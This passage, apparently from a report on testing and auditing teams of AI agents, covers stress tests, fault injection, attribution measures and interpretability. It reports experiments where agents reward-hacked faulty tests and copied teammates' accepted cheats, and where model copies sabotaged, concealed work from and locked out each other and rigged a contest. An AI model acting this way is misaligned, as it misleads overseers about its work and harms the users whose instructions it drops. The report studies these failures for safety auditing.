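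The executor has three options: check the required conditions and then act, act at once, or do nothing. The software carries out its choice in two versions of the task that differ in one fact, such as whether somebody has given the necessary approval. Fixed rules decide whether the action broke the policy, so no language model does the grading. These are the results over 960 matched comparisons with four models:

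| What the executor receives | Policy violations when the condition is not met | Task success when the condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| Real recommendation | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Placebo | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| Nothing | 1.0% | 55.9% |

Cutting the agents off from each other reduced violations, but without advice the executor also completed far fewer legitimate tasks, partly because it more often did nothing. An agent that never acts would get the best score in an audit that counts only violations, just as drones that hover score well when only conflicts are counted.

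A follow-up on 959 saved recommendations tested how the coordinator's advice affected the executor by replacing it with neutral text. In the 713 cases where the coordinator advised checking first, the executor never broke the policy with the advice and broke it 39 times with neutral text. In the 219 cases where the coordinator advised acting at once, the executor broke the policy 218 times with the advice and 21 times with neutral text. The overall violation rate therefore mostly reflects how often the coordinator advised acting at once.

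Zhu made this split after seeing earlier results, but 218 out of 219 is hardly chance. As coordinator, Claude Sonnet 5 never advised acting at once, while Qwen3 Next did in 78 of 240 cases. Since the same model filled every role in a team, we can't tell from the experiment whether Sonnet 5 would have resisted bad advice. A tester could find out by giving Sonnet 5 the recommendations Qwen3 Next wrote.

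Changing only the sender's label barely affected the violation rate (22.2%, compared with 22.7%). Adding an instruction that told the executor to treat recommendations as evidence rather than orders cut violations by 9.4 points, but also cut task success by 17.7 points. Adding an instruction to check the conditions first cut both by 8.9 points.

The follow-up also shows why a tester should choose the comparison in advance. The violation rate was 6.3% with neutral text, 4.2% with the recommendation masked, and 1.7% when the recommendation arrived only after the executor had decided. The executor had no real advice when it acted in any of these conditions, but the estimated effect of the advice ranges from about 16 to 21 points depending on which condition the tester uses as the baseline. A single changed action is also weak evidence of an effect, because the executor's action varied in 14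 of 192 cases when it received exactly the same prompt again.

Zhu also built 12 tasks in which only the coordinator's message told the executor where to look up a required condition. Delivering the message raised safe completion from 14.6% to 88.7% and cut violations from 10% to zero. A message with the wrong directions led to safe completion in 1 of 240 runs. Because the tasks were designed to need the message, this experiment is mainly a check that the method can detect helpful messages as well as harmful ones. All the tasks were artificial and allowed one action, so 21.4% is not an estimate of how often real teams break rules.

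### A scout that lies more and more often

To find out how much of a fault a team can tolerate, the tester has to vary the size of the fault rather than only compare runs with and without it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent has to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scouts, which are scripted programs. One scout sends false reports at a rate that is fixed within each run but varies between runs. The scouts' reports overlap, so a false one will eventually contradict a true one, but nobody warns the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

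Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops a scout once two others have contradicted it. Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on the north road and 50 km/h on the south road, and three scouts report 60 for the north road while the liar reports 10. The average is (60 + 60 + 60 + 10)/4 = 47.5, so "trust everyone" leads to the slower south road. Removing the liar's report raises the average to 60, which leads to the faster north road.

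As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between trusting every report and knowing which scout lies. The models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

A flat curve alone is not enough to pass such a test. An agent that ignored all the scouts would also have a flat curve, but it would often be wrong even when every scout told the truth. So the tester needs to measure accuracy without any lies as well as how fast accuracy falls as lying increases. When scouts rarely lie, the tester also needs many runs, because a short run may contain no lies.

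An agent can also trust others too little. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but the facts each agent held privately, taken together, favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Making agents more suspicious might help against the lying scout but would make this failure worse, so an audit should include both tests.

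For the drones, a tester could have C misreport whether the corridor is empty in 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of its messages. The other three should keep flying safely when C is occasionally wrong, and still use its correct reports.

### Removing an agent

The most obvious way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove it and see how much worse the team does. This leave-one-out test fails when agents can stand in for each other. Suppose that two checkers each catch every error in a report. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still catches every error. Both therefore appear useless, but a developer who removed both would have no checking left.

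The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by adding the agents one at a time in every possible order. An agent's value is the average improvement when it joins.

| Order of joining | Checker 1 adds | Checker 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, then 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

For a team *N* of *n* agents, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

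where the sum runs over every group *S* of agents that doesn't include agent *i*. The second bracket is what the agent adds to that group. The first is the share of orders in which exactly that group joins before it.

The Shapley value also misses something that matters for safety, namely whether the team can still succeed without a given agent. Suppose two drones have to photograph a crack from different angles to measure its depth, so that *v* = 1 with both and 0 with only one. Whichever drone joins last adds everything, so each has a Shapley value of ½, as each checker does. But losing one drone makes the measurement impossible, whereas losing one checker does no harm. Leave-one-out distinguishes the cases, giving each checker 0 and each drone 1. An auditor should therefore report both measures, or simply the team's results with each agent missing and with each pair missing.

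*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures on real teams of language models. For a team of *n* agents, leave-one-out needs *n* + 1 versions of the team, while the Shapley value needs 2ⁿ. That is 6 versions compared with 32 for five agents, and 11 compared with 1,024 for ten. In the paper's tests, methods that try many combinations of agents used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. Leave-one-out and these methods usually ranked agents similarly, with average correlations from 0.66 to 0.82.

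The exception was WorkBench, a set of office tasks, where two of the five agents had the same job of handling customer records and email, much like the two checkers. Adding the second agent brought no gain, so leave-one-out rated most of the team as nearly worthless. The Shapley value also counted what agents added to smaller groups, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

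An agent's measured importance also depends on how the tester changes the agent. Lu and colleagues tried removing it, asking a language model to imagine the team without it, replacing its underlying model, and improving its prompt. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft, they measured how evenly importance was spread, from 0 if one agent has it all to 1 if all agents have equal shares. For teams with a central coordinator, the figure was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced the models.

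The coordinator explains much of this difference. A team built around a coordinator can't work without one, but another model can often do the job, so the coordinator looks vital when removed and ordinary when replaced. Both results are correct, because removal tests how much the team depends on a role, while replacement tests how much the choice of model for that role matters.

Imagined removal uses far fewer tokens than real removal (410,000 compared with 2.17 million on PlanCraft), but it is unreliable. The language model's prediction was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because it expected the team to succeed when the team failed. More capable models did not consistently predict better. Chen and colleagues also found that prediction was a poor substitute for running the team. Four real continuations of each message ranked the messages almost as reliably as sixteen did (a correlation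 of 0.69 with a separate set of sixteen, compared with 0.73). A model trained on the same kind of data to predict the results reached only 0.29.

The ranking can also change with the outcome measured. Lu and colleagues tested MDTeamGPT, a team of medical agents, on diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning. Changing the specialist agent's model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, while changing the safety reviewer's model lowered both. Replacing the models of three agents that did little for accuracy raised the ethics score by 4 points without reducing accuracy, while removing three agents lowered it by 4.6. An auditor who tested only removal would have missed the improvement.

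### Situations the team has never met

Removing an agent may put the others in a situation that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a reviewer always receives a plan from a planner. Without the planner, the reviewer's input is blank where the plan should be, and it may stop, report the problem or invent a plan. The test then measures the reviewer's response to a missing plan as well as the value of the planner's advice.

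Chen and colleagues put a limit on the resulting error:

|error| ≤ (*V*ₘₐₓ − *V*ₘᵢₙ) × *d*.

Here *V*ₘₐₓ and *V*ₘᵢₙ are the best and worst average results over everything the next agent might read. The distance *d* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the removal changes what that agent reads. If the planner never sends an empty message in normal use and the reviewer reads its messages word for word, *d* is 1, and the error can be as large as the whole range of results. Running the test more often doesn't reduce this error, because every run contains the same unnatural gap.

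Replacing the planner's message with a matched one, rather than deleting it, ensures that the reviewer still gets the kind of message it normally receives. The tester has the planner write several alternatives for the same situation, continues the run from each one and compares the results. The message from another example in the latent audit and the placebo in *SwarmSafe-Delta* serve the same purpose but are less natural, because the message is about the wrong question and the placebo contains no advice.

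Chen and colleagues measured the difference on 150 maths problems with a team of three agents. They took the average result with the first agent's ordinary messages and subtracted the result with its message deleted. On the 52 problems where the choice of message mattered most, the average difference was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for half of these problems it was below −0.08 or above 0.19. Some of that spread is noise from the small number of continuations. Deleting messages may therefore give a reasonable average over many problems, but it is a poor guide to what any single message was worth.

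Matched replacements can miss a fault that an agent repeats every time. If a coordinator always advises acting immediately, every alternative it writes will contain the same bad advice, and the comparison will show no effect. Replacing the message with a neutral placebo or a message from a different model would expose the fault.

Removal is still the right test when the agent might really disappear. Drone C's battery can fail mid-flight, so the tester wants to know what A, B and D do when C goes silent, even if that situation is unfamiliar to them.

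## Stress tests: faults, overload, conflict and copied cheating

A stress test pushes the team to or beyond the conditions its designers planned for, to find out what makes it fail. One kind is fault injection, and a simple example is switching off drone C on purpose in mid-flight. A perturbation test instead measures what one message or agent contributes.

Testers need to cause some faults deliberately. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between language-model agents, notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. If the drones' radio drops B's warning at the corridor once in 10,000 flights, a tester who blocks the warning can see the effect on the first flight.

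### Faults in agents, messages and tools

| Place | Typical faults | Example in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Goes silent, slows down, forgets earlier steps, states something false | C's battery fails inside the corridor |
| Message | Gets lost, arrives late, arrives twice, reaches the wrong agent | B's "entering from the east" arrives ten seconds late |
| Tool or outside service | Doesn't respond, returns half an answer, returns old data | The shared map still shows the corridor as empty |

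The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) injects faults at similar points: messages between agents, calls to the language model, and calls to tools. It records matching traces of runs with and without the fault, though users have to compare the traces themselves.

Teams of language models more often fail by passing on well-written but wrong information than by crashing, and these failures are harder to notice. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that an error seems more authoritative each time an agent relays it, and recommends injecting faults wherever one agent hands work to another. For example, agent C might tell agent B "the corridor looked empty a minute ago", and B might then tell agent A "the corridor is empty". A tester can inject C's sentence and check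 whether the age of the observation still reaches A.

The same paper describes two ways to create such faults. Testers can alter a correct output from a clean run, or replay a failure from an earlier trial. Replayed failures are more realistic, but testers have to alter outputs to simulate a failure that hasn't happened yet.

Few developers run stress tests. Huo and colleagues cite evidence from open-source agent projects that only 7% to 8% of tests cover qualities such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those cover security.

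### MAS-FIRE: 15 faults in three teams

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three existing teams of language-model agents. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and includes a judge that sends wrong answers back for correction. Camel shops on a simulated website, with one agent giving instructions and another carrying them out. Each team ran with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3.

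The researchers caused faults in three ways, without changing the teams' internal design. They rewrote prompts, for example to give one agent two conflicting roles. They altered an agent's output before it reached another agent or a tool. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the subtler changes, such as turning "likely" into a definite statement. They also rerouted messages, so that a message returned to its sender, arrived many times, or went to agents that had no use for it.

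For each fault, they calculated a robustness score:

robustness = tasks solved with the fault / tasks solved without it,

counting only tasks that the team had solved without the fault. These are some of the scores, with ranges where they differed by model or type of fault:

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to trust another agent without checking | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
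| Contradictory or vague task | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Two conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Faulty plan | As low as 44% | Above 89% |
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | Above 93% | Not tested |

Message faults did the least damage because MetaGPT has ordinary code that discards duplicates and messages meant for other roles. Contradictory instructions did far more damage, since no simple filter can determine which instruction the user meant. In some runs an agent noticed the contradiction but had no way to ask the user. A developer could fix that by adding a channel for questions, without changing the model.

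The layout of the team also mattered. In MetaGPT, a bad plan goes straight to the next role, while in Table-Critic a judge can reject it first. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made some agents in six systems produce errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other layouts. When agents could challenge each other's work and an added inspector corrected messages, the systems recovered from up to 96.4% of the errors.

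The 6% and 71% in the first row show that GPT-5 did much worse than DeepSeek-V3, although it is the stronger model. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 usually followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway. This is poor evidence that weaker models make safer teams, since a model that ignores bad instructions may ignore good ones too. It does suggest that a check shouldn't depend on an instruction in a prompt. If ordinary code had sent every answer for an independent check, a corrupted prompt could not have switched the check off.

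Jia and colleagues also measured how often a team reacted to a fault, repaired it, and then succeeded at the task. With faulty tool calls, the teams reacted at least 85% of the time and repaired every fault they reacted to, yet final success in those runs could be as low as about 61%. A tester who checked only that the agent retried and the call went through would overestimate how well the team recovers.

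Each result comes from one run per task, so luck can distort the scores of less reliable teams. With GPT-5, Camel solved only 37.8% of its tasks without any fault. If its success were pure luck, it would solve a previously solved task again only 37.8% of the time, and its robustness score would be 37.8% even with no fault injected. Repeating the fault-free runs would show how much of a drop is due to luck. Luck can't explain MetaGPT's fall to zero, because with GPT-5 it solved 99% of its tasks without faults.

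### Too many combinations

*MAS-FIRE* tests one type of fault at a time, but faults can coincide. Suppose the four drones share the tunnel with a controller at the corridor, and each of these five agents can be normal, silent, late or wrong. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Running each one 200 times, the number needed to measure a difference of a few percentage points, would take 204,800 flights. Ten agents would have more than a million combinations, before any repeats.

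Pairwise coverage, a common compromise in software testing, uses a small set of tests in which every condition of each agent occurs at least once with every condition of every other agent. With four conditions per agent, any two agents have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of conditions, and each test covers one of them, so at least 16 tests are needed. For five agents, 16 are enough. Each cell in this grid is one test and lists the conditions of C, D and the controller, in that order (N = normal, S = silent, L = late, W = wrong).

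| | B normal | B silent | B late | B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A normal** | N N N | S L W | L W S | W S L |
| **A silent** | S S S | N W L | W L N | L N W |
| **A late** | L L L | W N S | N S W | S W N |
| **A wrong** | W W W | L S N | S N L | N L S |

The test where A is silent and D is late, for example, is the cell in the second row with L in the middle. In that test, B is also late, C is wrong and the controller is normal. The 10 pairs of agents give 160 pairs of conditions, and each of the 16 tests covers 10 of them, so the grid covers every pair exactly once.

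The grid can miss failures that need three conditions at once. It covers 16 of the 64 possible combinations of conditions for three agents, and none of those 16 has A, B and C all silent. If the controller needs a report from at least one of those three before it reopens the corridor, the team will cope with any two of them silent and get stuck only when all three are.

Another weakness of the grid is that every test has four faulty agents and one normal one, except the test where everything is normal. When a run with four faults fails, the tester can't easily tell why, and one fault can hide another. For example, if the controller is silent and no drone may enter without its permission, a false message about the corridor can't cause a collision. It makes sense to add the 15 tests in which just one agent is faulty, for a total of 31, which is still only 3% of the full set.

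Pairwise coverage also ignores timing, even though a late message may be harmless in open tunnel but disastrous at the corridor. It covers only the conditions on the tester's list. *FLARE* (2026), which tests teams of language models with automatically generated inputs, points out that nobody has formally described the range of behaviour such teams can show. Even descriptions of what each agent should do are usually scattered across prompts, code comments and configuration files. A tester who reports full pairwise coverage should therefore also report the list of conditions.

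### Searching for the most likely failure

A tester can have software search for failures instead of working through a list. Adaptive stress testing does this by looking for the most probable path to a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They looked for the most likely failure because almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. Car designers, for example, learn little from a test in which an oncoming driver swerves into the car's lane too late for it to avoid a crash.

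A disturbance is anything uncertain in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's next turn. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation, the search tries to

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Suppose drone A would be pushed into the wall by either one violent gust, with a chance of 1 in 1,000,000, or three moderate gusts in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 50. The three moderate gusts together have a chance of 1 in 125,000, which is eight times that of the violent gust, so the failure to report is the one they cause.

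The software learns by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning, but its reward is for making the system fail. At each step it receives log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), which is a larger penalty for a less likely disturbance. Adding up logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. At the end it receives a bonus if the run failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The penalty tells the search that a near miss is closer to what it wants than a wide one. The search then works as follows:

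1. Start the simulation from the same initial state.
2. At each step, draw a new disturbance or pick one tried before. Among those tried before, pick the one with the highest *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). *Q* is the average reward that followed it, *N* is the number of visits to this point, *n* is the number of times the search has picked it, and *c* sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried options.
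3. On reaching a point it hasn't visited before, draw disturbances at random until the run ends.
4. Add up the rewards and update *Q* for every choice along the path.
5. Save the path if it is the best so far, and start again.

The search controls only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it doesn't need access to the system's internal state. The same seeds always produce the same run, so engineers can replay any failure the search finds. Working without internal access was essential for ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues received from the US Federal Aviation Administration as compiled software with a hidden internal state.

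A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search ran 2,000 simulations of each, so 18 in 100 isn't an accident rate. The other 82 encounters aren't proven safe either, since the search may have missed a failure.

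Both aircraft carried the system, and the two copies exchanged messages so that they wouldn't send both pilots up or both down. Some of the failures were therefore coordination failures, which tests of one aircraft can't reveal. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted to the advice. That pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and the system reversed its advice too late. The search also found cases where a pilot first did the opposite of what the system advised, which Lee and colleagues considered very unusual in practice. The search uses the simulator's probabilities to judge which failures are likely, so its results are only as good as those probabilities.

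Lee and colleagues passed their findings to the ACAS X developers, and in September 2018 the aviation standards body RTCA accepted the system as the successor to TCAS. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS. A system can therefore be safer than the one it replaces even if a search finds failures in it.

A variant called differential adaptive stress testing compares two such systems. It runs two simulators on the same seeds and searches for disturbances that make the new system fail but not the old one. For the drones, this would be a good test after every software update, because it searches for failures the update introduced.

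More recent work adapts the same idea to other systems. Paduraru and colleagues propose searching, within a fixed budget, for small, realistic changes that make a team of language models break a rule. The search would produce a replayable run that marks the first broken rule. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) look for failures that come from interactions between a car's perception, planning and control. Unlike DisQ, which only selects starting states, these methods also search through what happens afterwards.

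A cost budget is a sensible replacement for probabilities, which are rarely known for language-model teams. Engineers can estimate the chance of a gust from weather records, and Lee and colleagues had a model of pilots' behaviour based on national radar data. Nobody has comparable data on how often a planner will misread an email. The search can still find the lowest-cost way to break the team, but this may not be the most likely way for the team to fail.

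### More agents, a flooded queue and incompatible goals

A system can fail without any fault if it has more agents or more work than it can handle. If each crossing of the corridor takes 30 seconds, the corridor can handle at most 120 crossings per hour, so twelve drones that each need ten crossings an hour will fill it. A thirteenth would only add to the queue. An audit should include runs below, at and above that limit to show whether an overloaded team slows down or stops working.

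Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game, with a shared forum and code repository. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

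Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 did so while working on shared files. All three would have looked good at teamwork if the test had counted only merged changes. The games were bad in every case, so better coordination didn't produce better games.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly flooded it by asking for a slot about 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. The damage comes from many agents adopting the same tactic, so a test of a single agent might miss it. One agent sending 30 requests a second would need 22 hours to send 2.4 million, and the test might show only that it repeats its requests and gets its jobs done.

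Copies of a model are especially likely to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents started on an early version of a game project simultaneously, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. Network engineers have long dealt with similar collisions by making each sender wait a random time before trying again, with waits that tend to get longer after each failure. The same rule could work for agents, and an overload test would show whether they follow it.

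In the conflicting-goals experiment mentioned earlier, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python service in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with each other's work, tried to hide what they were doing, and in many episodes locked each other out.

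Anthropic sorted the outcomes into force (one agent locks the others out), passivity (all but one give up), truce (all agree to a resolution) and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

The 98% figure leaves out some of what happened during the runs. In some Mythos runs, one agent first won by force, then undid the damage and agreed to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers gave up their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for a contest that seemed neutral but that it would probably win. A tester who recorded only the final state would miss both the temporary lockouts and the biased contest. A stricter pass criterion for safety-critical work would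 require the agents to stop and ask a human before any of them interferes with another. In many of the truces, the agents asked a human to step in, but only after the sabotage.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid fixed the design and main analysis of each experiment before running it (preregistration).

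Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions banned tricks such as writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. Any agent that passed the test had cheated. Most experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

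When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record. The record listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Nobody planted a cheater in these teams. In the first round, with the record still empty, 33% of agents cheated, and Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When lone agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

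| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid points out that this may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

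Agents may copy the cheat because the "accepted" label works as permission, or because the cheat gives them a method, since it is the only code in the record that passes. The evidence supports both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label matters. Most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that the method matters too. In another experiment, a language model reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and cheated in 59 of the 172 cases. A runtime reviewer can therefore reject almost every cheat and still leave them in the record for other agents to copy. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

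To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

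The gap between 44% and 2% doesn't prove copying on its own, because agents also cheated more after seeing honest neighbours fail (14% with six failing teammates, compared with none with an empty record), and such failures were common in the networks. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause and effect, and they also support copying. But cheating doesn't always spread. When the networks went on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so an auditor should use several tasks.

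Single-agent tests would miss this for two reasons. First, the 7% cheating rate that gpt-5.6-luna shows when run alone might look tolerable, even though it makes cheating likely in a group. If 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating and act independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%, and one accepted cheat is enough to change how the others behave. Second, an agent tested alone never sees a teammate's accepted cheat, so repeating the test would only make the 7% estimate more precise.

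An audit can test for copied cheating by putting an accepted cheat in the shared record and measuring how many agents copy it. The same set-up can test safeguards. When a cheat had no label, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. A similar warning in a note beside an accepted cheat in the record had almost no effect. In a direct comparison, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. Warnings therefore need to reach the team before the system accepts the work. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

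Agents can also carry the habit of cheating into other work. In one experiment, Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Starting a fresh agent between tasks may be an easy precaution, and testers can check whether it works before deployment.

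### Are staged stresses realistic?

These tests may describe situations that never arise in real use. Few developers would tell a judge to trust every answer unconditionally, as Jia and colleagues did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behaviour than its identical Claude copies, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

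This is a good objection to treating the results as forecasts. The rate of failures in service is

P(failure) = P(stress) × P(failure | stress),

plus whatever fails without the stress. A stress test measures only P(failure | stress), the chance of failure once the stress occurs. If a cheat enters the shared record in 1 project out of 200, a 94% copying rate means an occasional bad project. If it happens in every second project, the same 94% means that the team is unusable. The bench can't supply P(stress), which has to come from records of real use.

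The objection is weaker when the aim of a stress test is to find faults to fix. Some of the stresses also have real counterparts. A behaviour that Anthropic had seen in deployment inspired its conflicting-goals test. In Vaid's teams with a live record, the cheating began without a planted cheater.

Unrealistic tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Vaid showed agents either a real cheat written by another agent or one invented by the experimenters. The agents copied the real cheat in 48 of 84 cases (57%) and the invented one in 11 of 84 (13%). That difference is a good reason to replay faults from earlier runs where possible.

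A tester can also check whether a scenario can be survived. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) does this with a planner, a program that searches for any sequence of actions that would succeed. On 10,000 generated scenarios for the game Flappy Bird, one planner found that 6,938 were impossible, so failing them would not be evidence of a fault in the agent. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, fewer than 40 out of 10,000 were impossible. The check depends on a fast planner, and another one ran out of time on 7,711 of the Flappy Bird scenarios.

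An impossible task can still be a fair test if the agent can respond acceptably without completing it. No honest agent could pass Vaid's faulty tests, but any agent could report that they were faulty. If C's battery dies in the corridor, the other drones can't finish the inspection, but they can stay out of the corridor, call the operator and return to the entrance while they still have enough power.

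## Interpretability audits: examining what agents represent internally

Suppose a yellow and a blue drone team both pass every test in a mock tunnel. In both teams, drone B waits whenever it meets drone A at the corridor. The yellow team's B waits because its network registers A's message. The blue team's B waits because it sees a lamp at the east end of the mock corridor, and in training the drone that saw the lamp always had to wait. In a real tunnel without the lamp, the blue team's drones may collide.

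Repeating the same tests can't distinguish the teams, because their policies choose the same action for every observation that occurs in those tests. Removing the lamp would distinguish them, but only a tester who suspected that the lamp mattered would try it. If the tester can see that B's network responds strongly to the lamp and hardly at all to the message, removing the lamp is the obvious next test. Internal evidence is useful mainly because it suggests which behavioural test to run. The Q-value gap already uses internal evidence in a simple way, by comparing the agents' own estimates of their return.

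### Policies that act through named concepts

In an ordinary policy network, the observation passes through layers of numbers that nobody has labelled. A concept bottleneck adds a layer in which each value stands for something a person chose in advance, such as "another drone is in the corridor". The rest of the network sees only this layer:

*c* = *g*(*o*), *a* = *f*(*c*),

where *o* is the observation, *c* the list of concept values and *a* the action. A tester can read *c* and also overwrite it. For example, the tester can change "another drone is in the corridor" from 0 to 1 while the camera still shows an empty corridor. If drone A brakes, its policy uses the concept. If A flies on whatever the value, its policy ignores the other drones.

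In *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022) applied this design to teams of agents that learn together. The resulting policies performed as well as ordinary ones. By overwriting concepts, the researchers could identify which environments require coordination and detect when agents had learned to coordinate even though they didn't need to. They also found evidence that the method exposes lazy agents, which leave the work to others.

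In the tunnel, a tester could scramble one drone's concepts at a time and measure how much the team's result suffers. If scrambling C's concepts changes nothing, C probably contributes nothing. Scrambling only what each drone represents about its teammates would show whether the team coordinates at all. These tests examine how the drones actually work together, whereas the proof method of Molinghen and colleagues establishes what a task requires. Four drones might come to depend on each other in a tunnel that one could inspect alone, and the operator would want to know this before one of them breaks down.

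The developer has to choose the concepts and build them in before training, so an auditor can't apply this method to a finished policy from a supplier. The list of concepts may also be incomplete. If dust matters and no concept covers it, the network may learn to encode information about dust in the exact value of another concept, say 0.91 for a clear view and 0.97 for a dusty one. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it means the named concepts no longer fully explain the action.

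Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, propose a bottleneck that learns its concepts without labels. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent's network condenses its past observations and actions into a hidden state.
2. From this state it fills a fixed number of concept slots. For each slot it computes a vector *c*⁺ for "present", a vector *c*⁻ for "absent" and a probability *p*, and combines them as *c* = *p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻.
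3. In training, one decoder has to reconstruct the agent's observation from its concepts, and another has to reconstruct the whole state of the environment from all the agents' concepts together.
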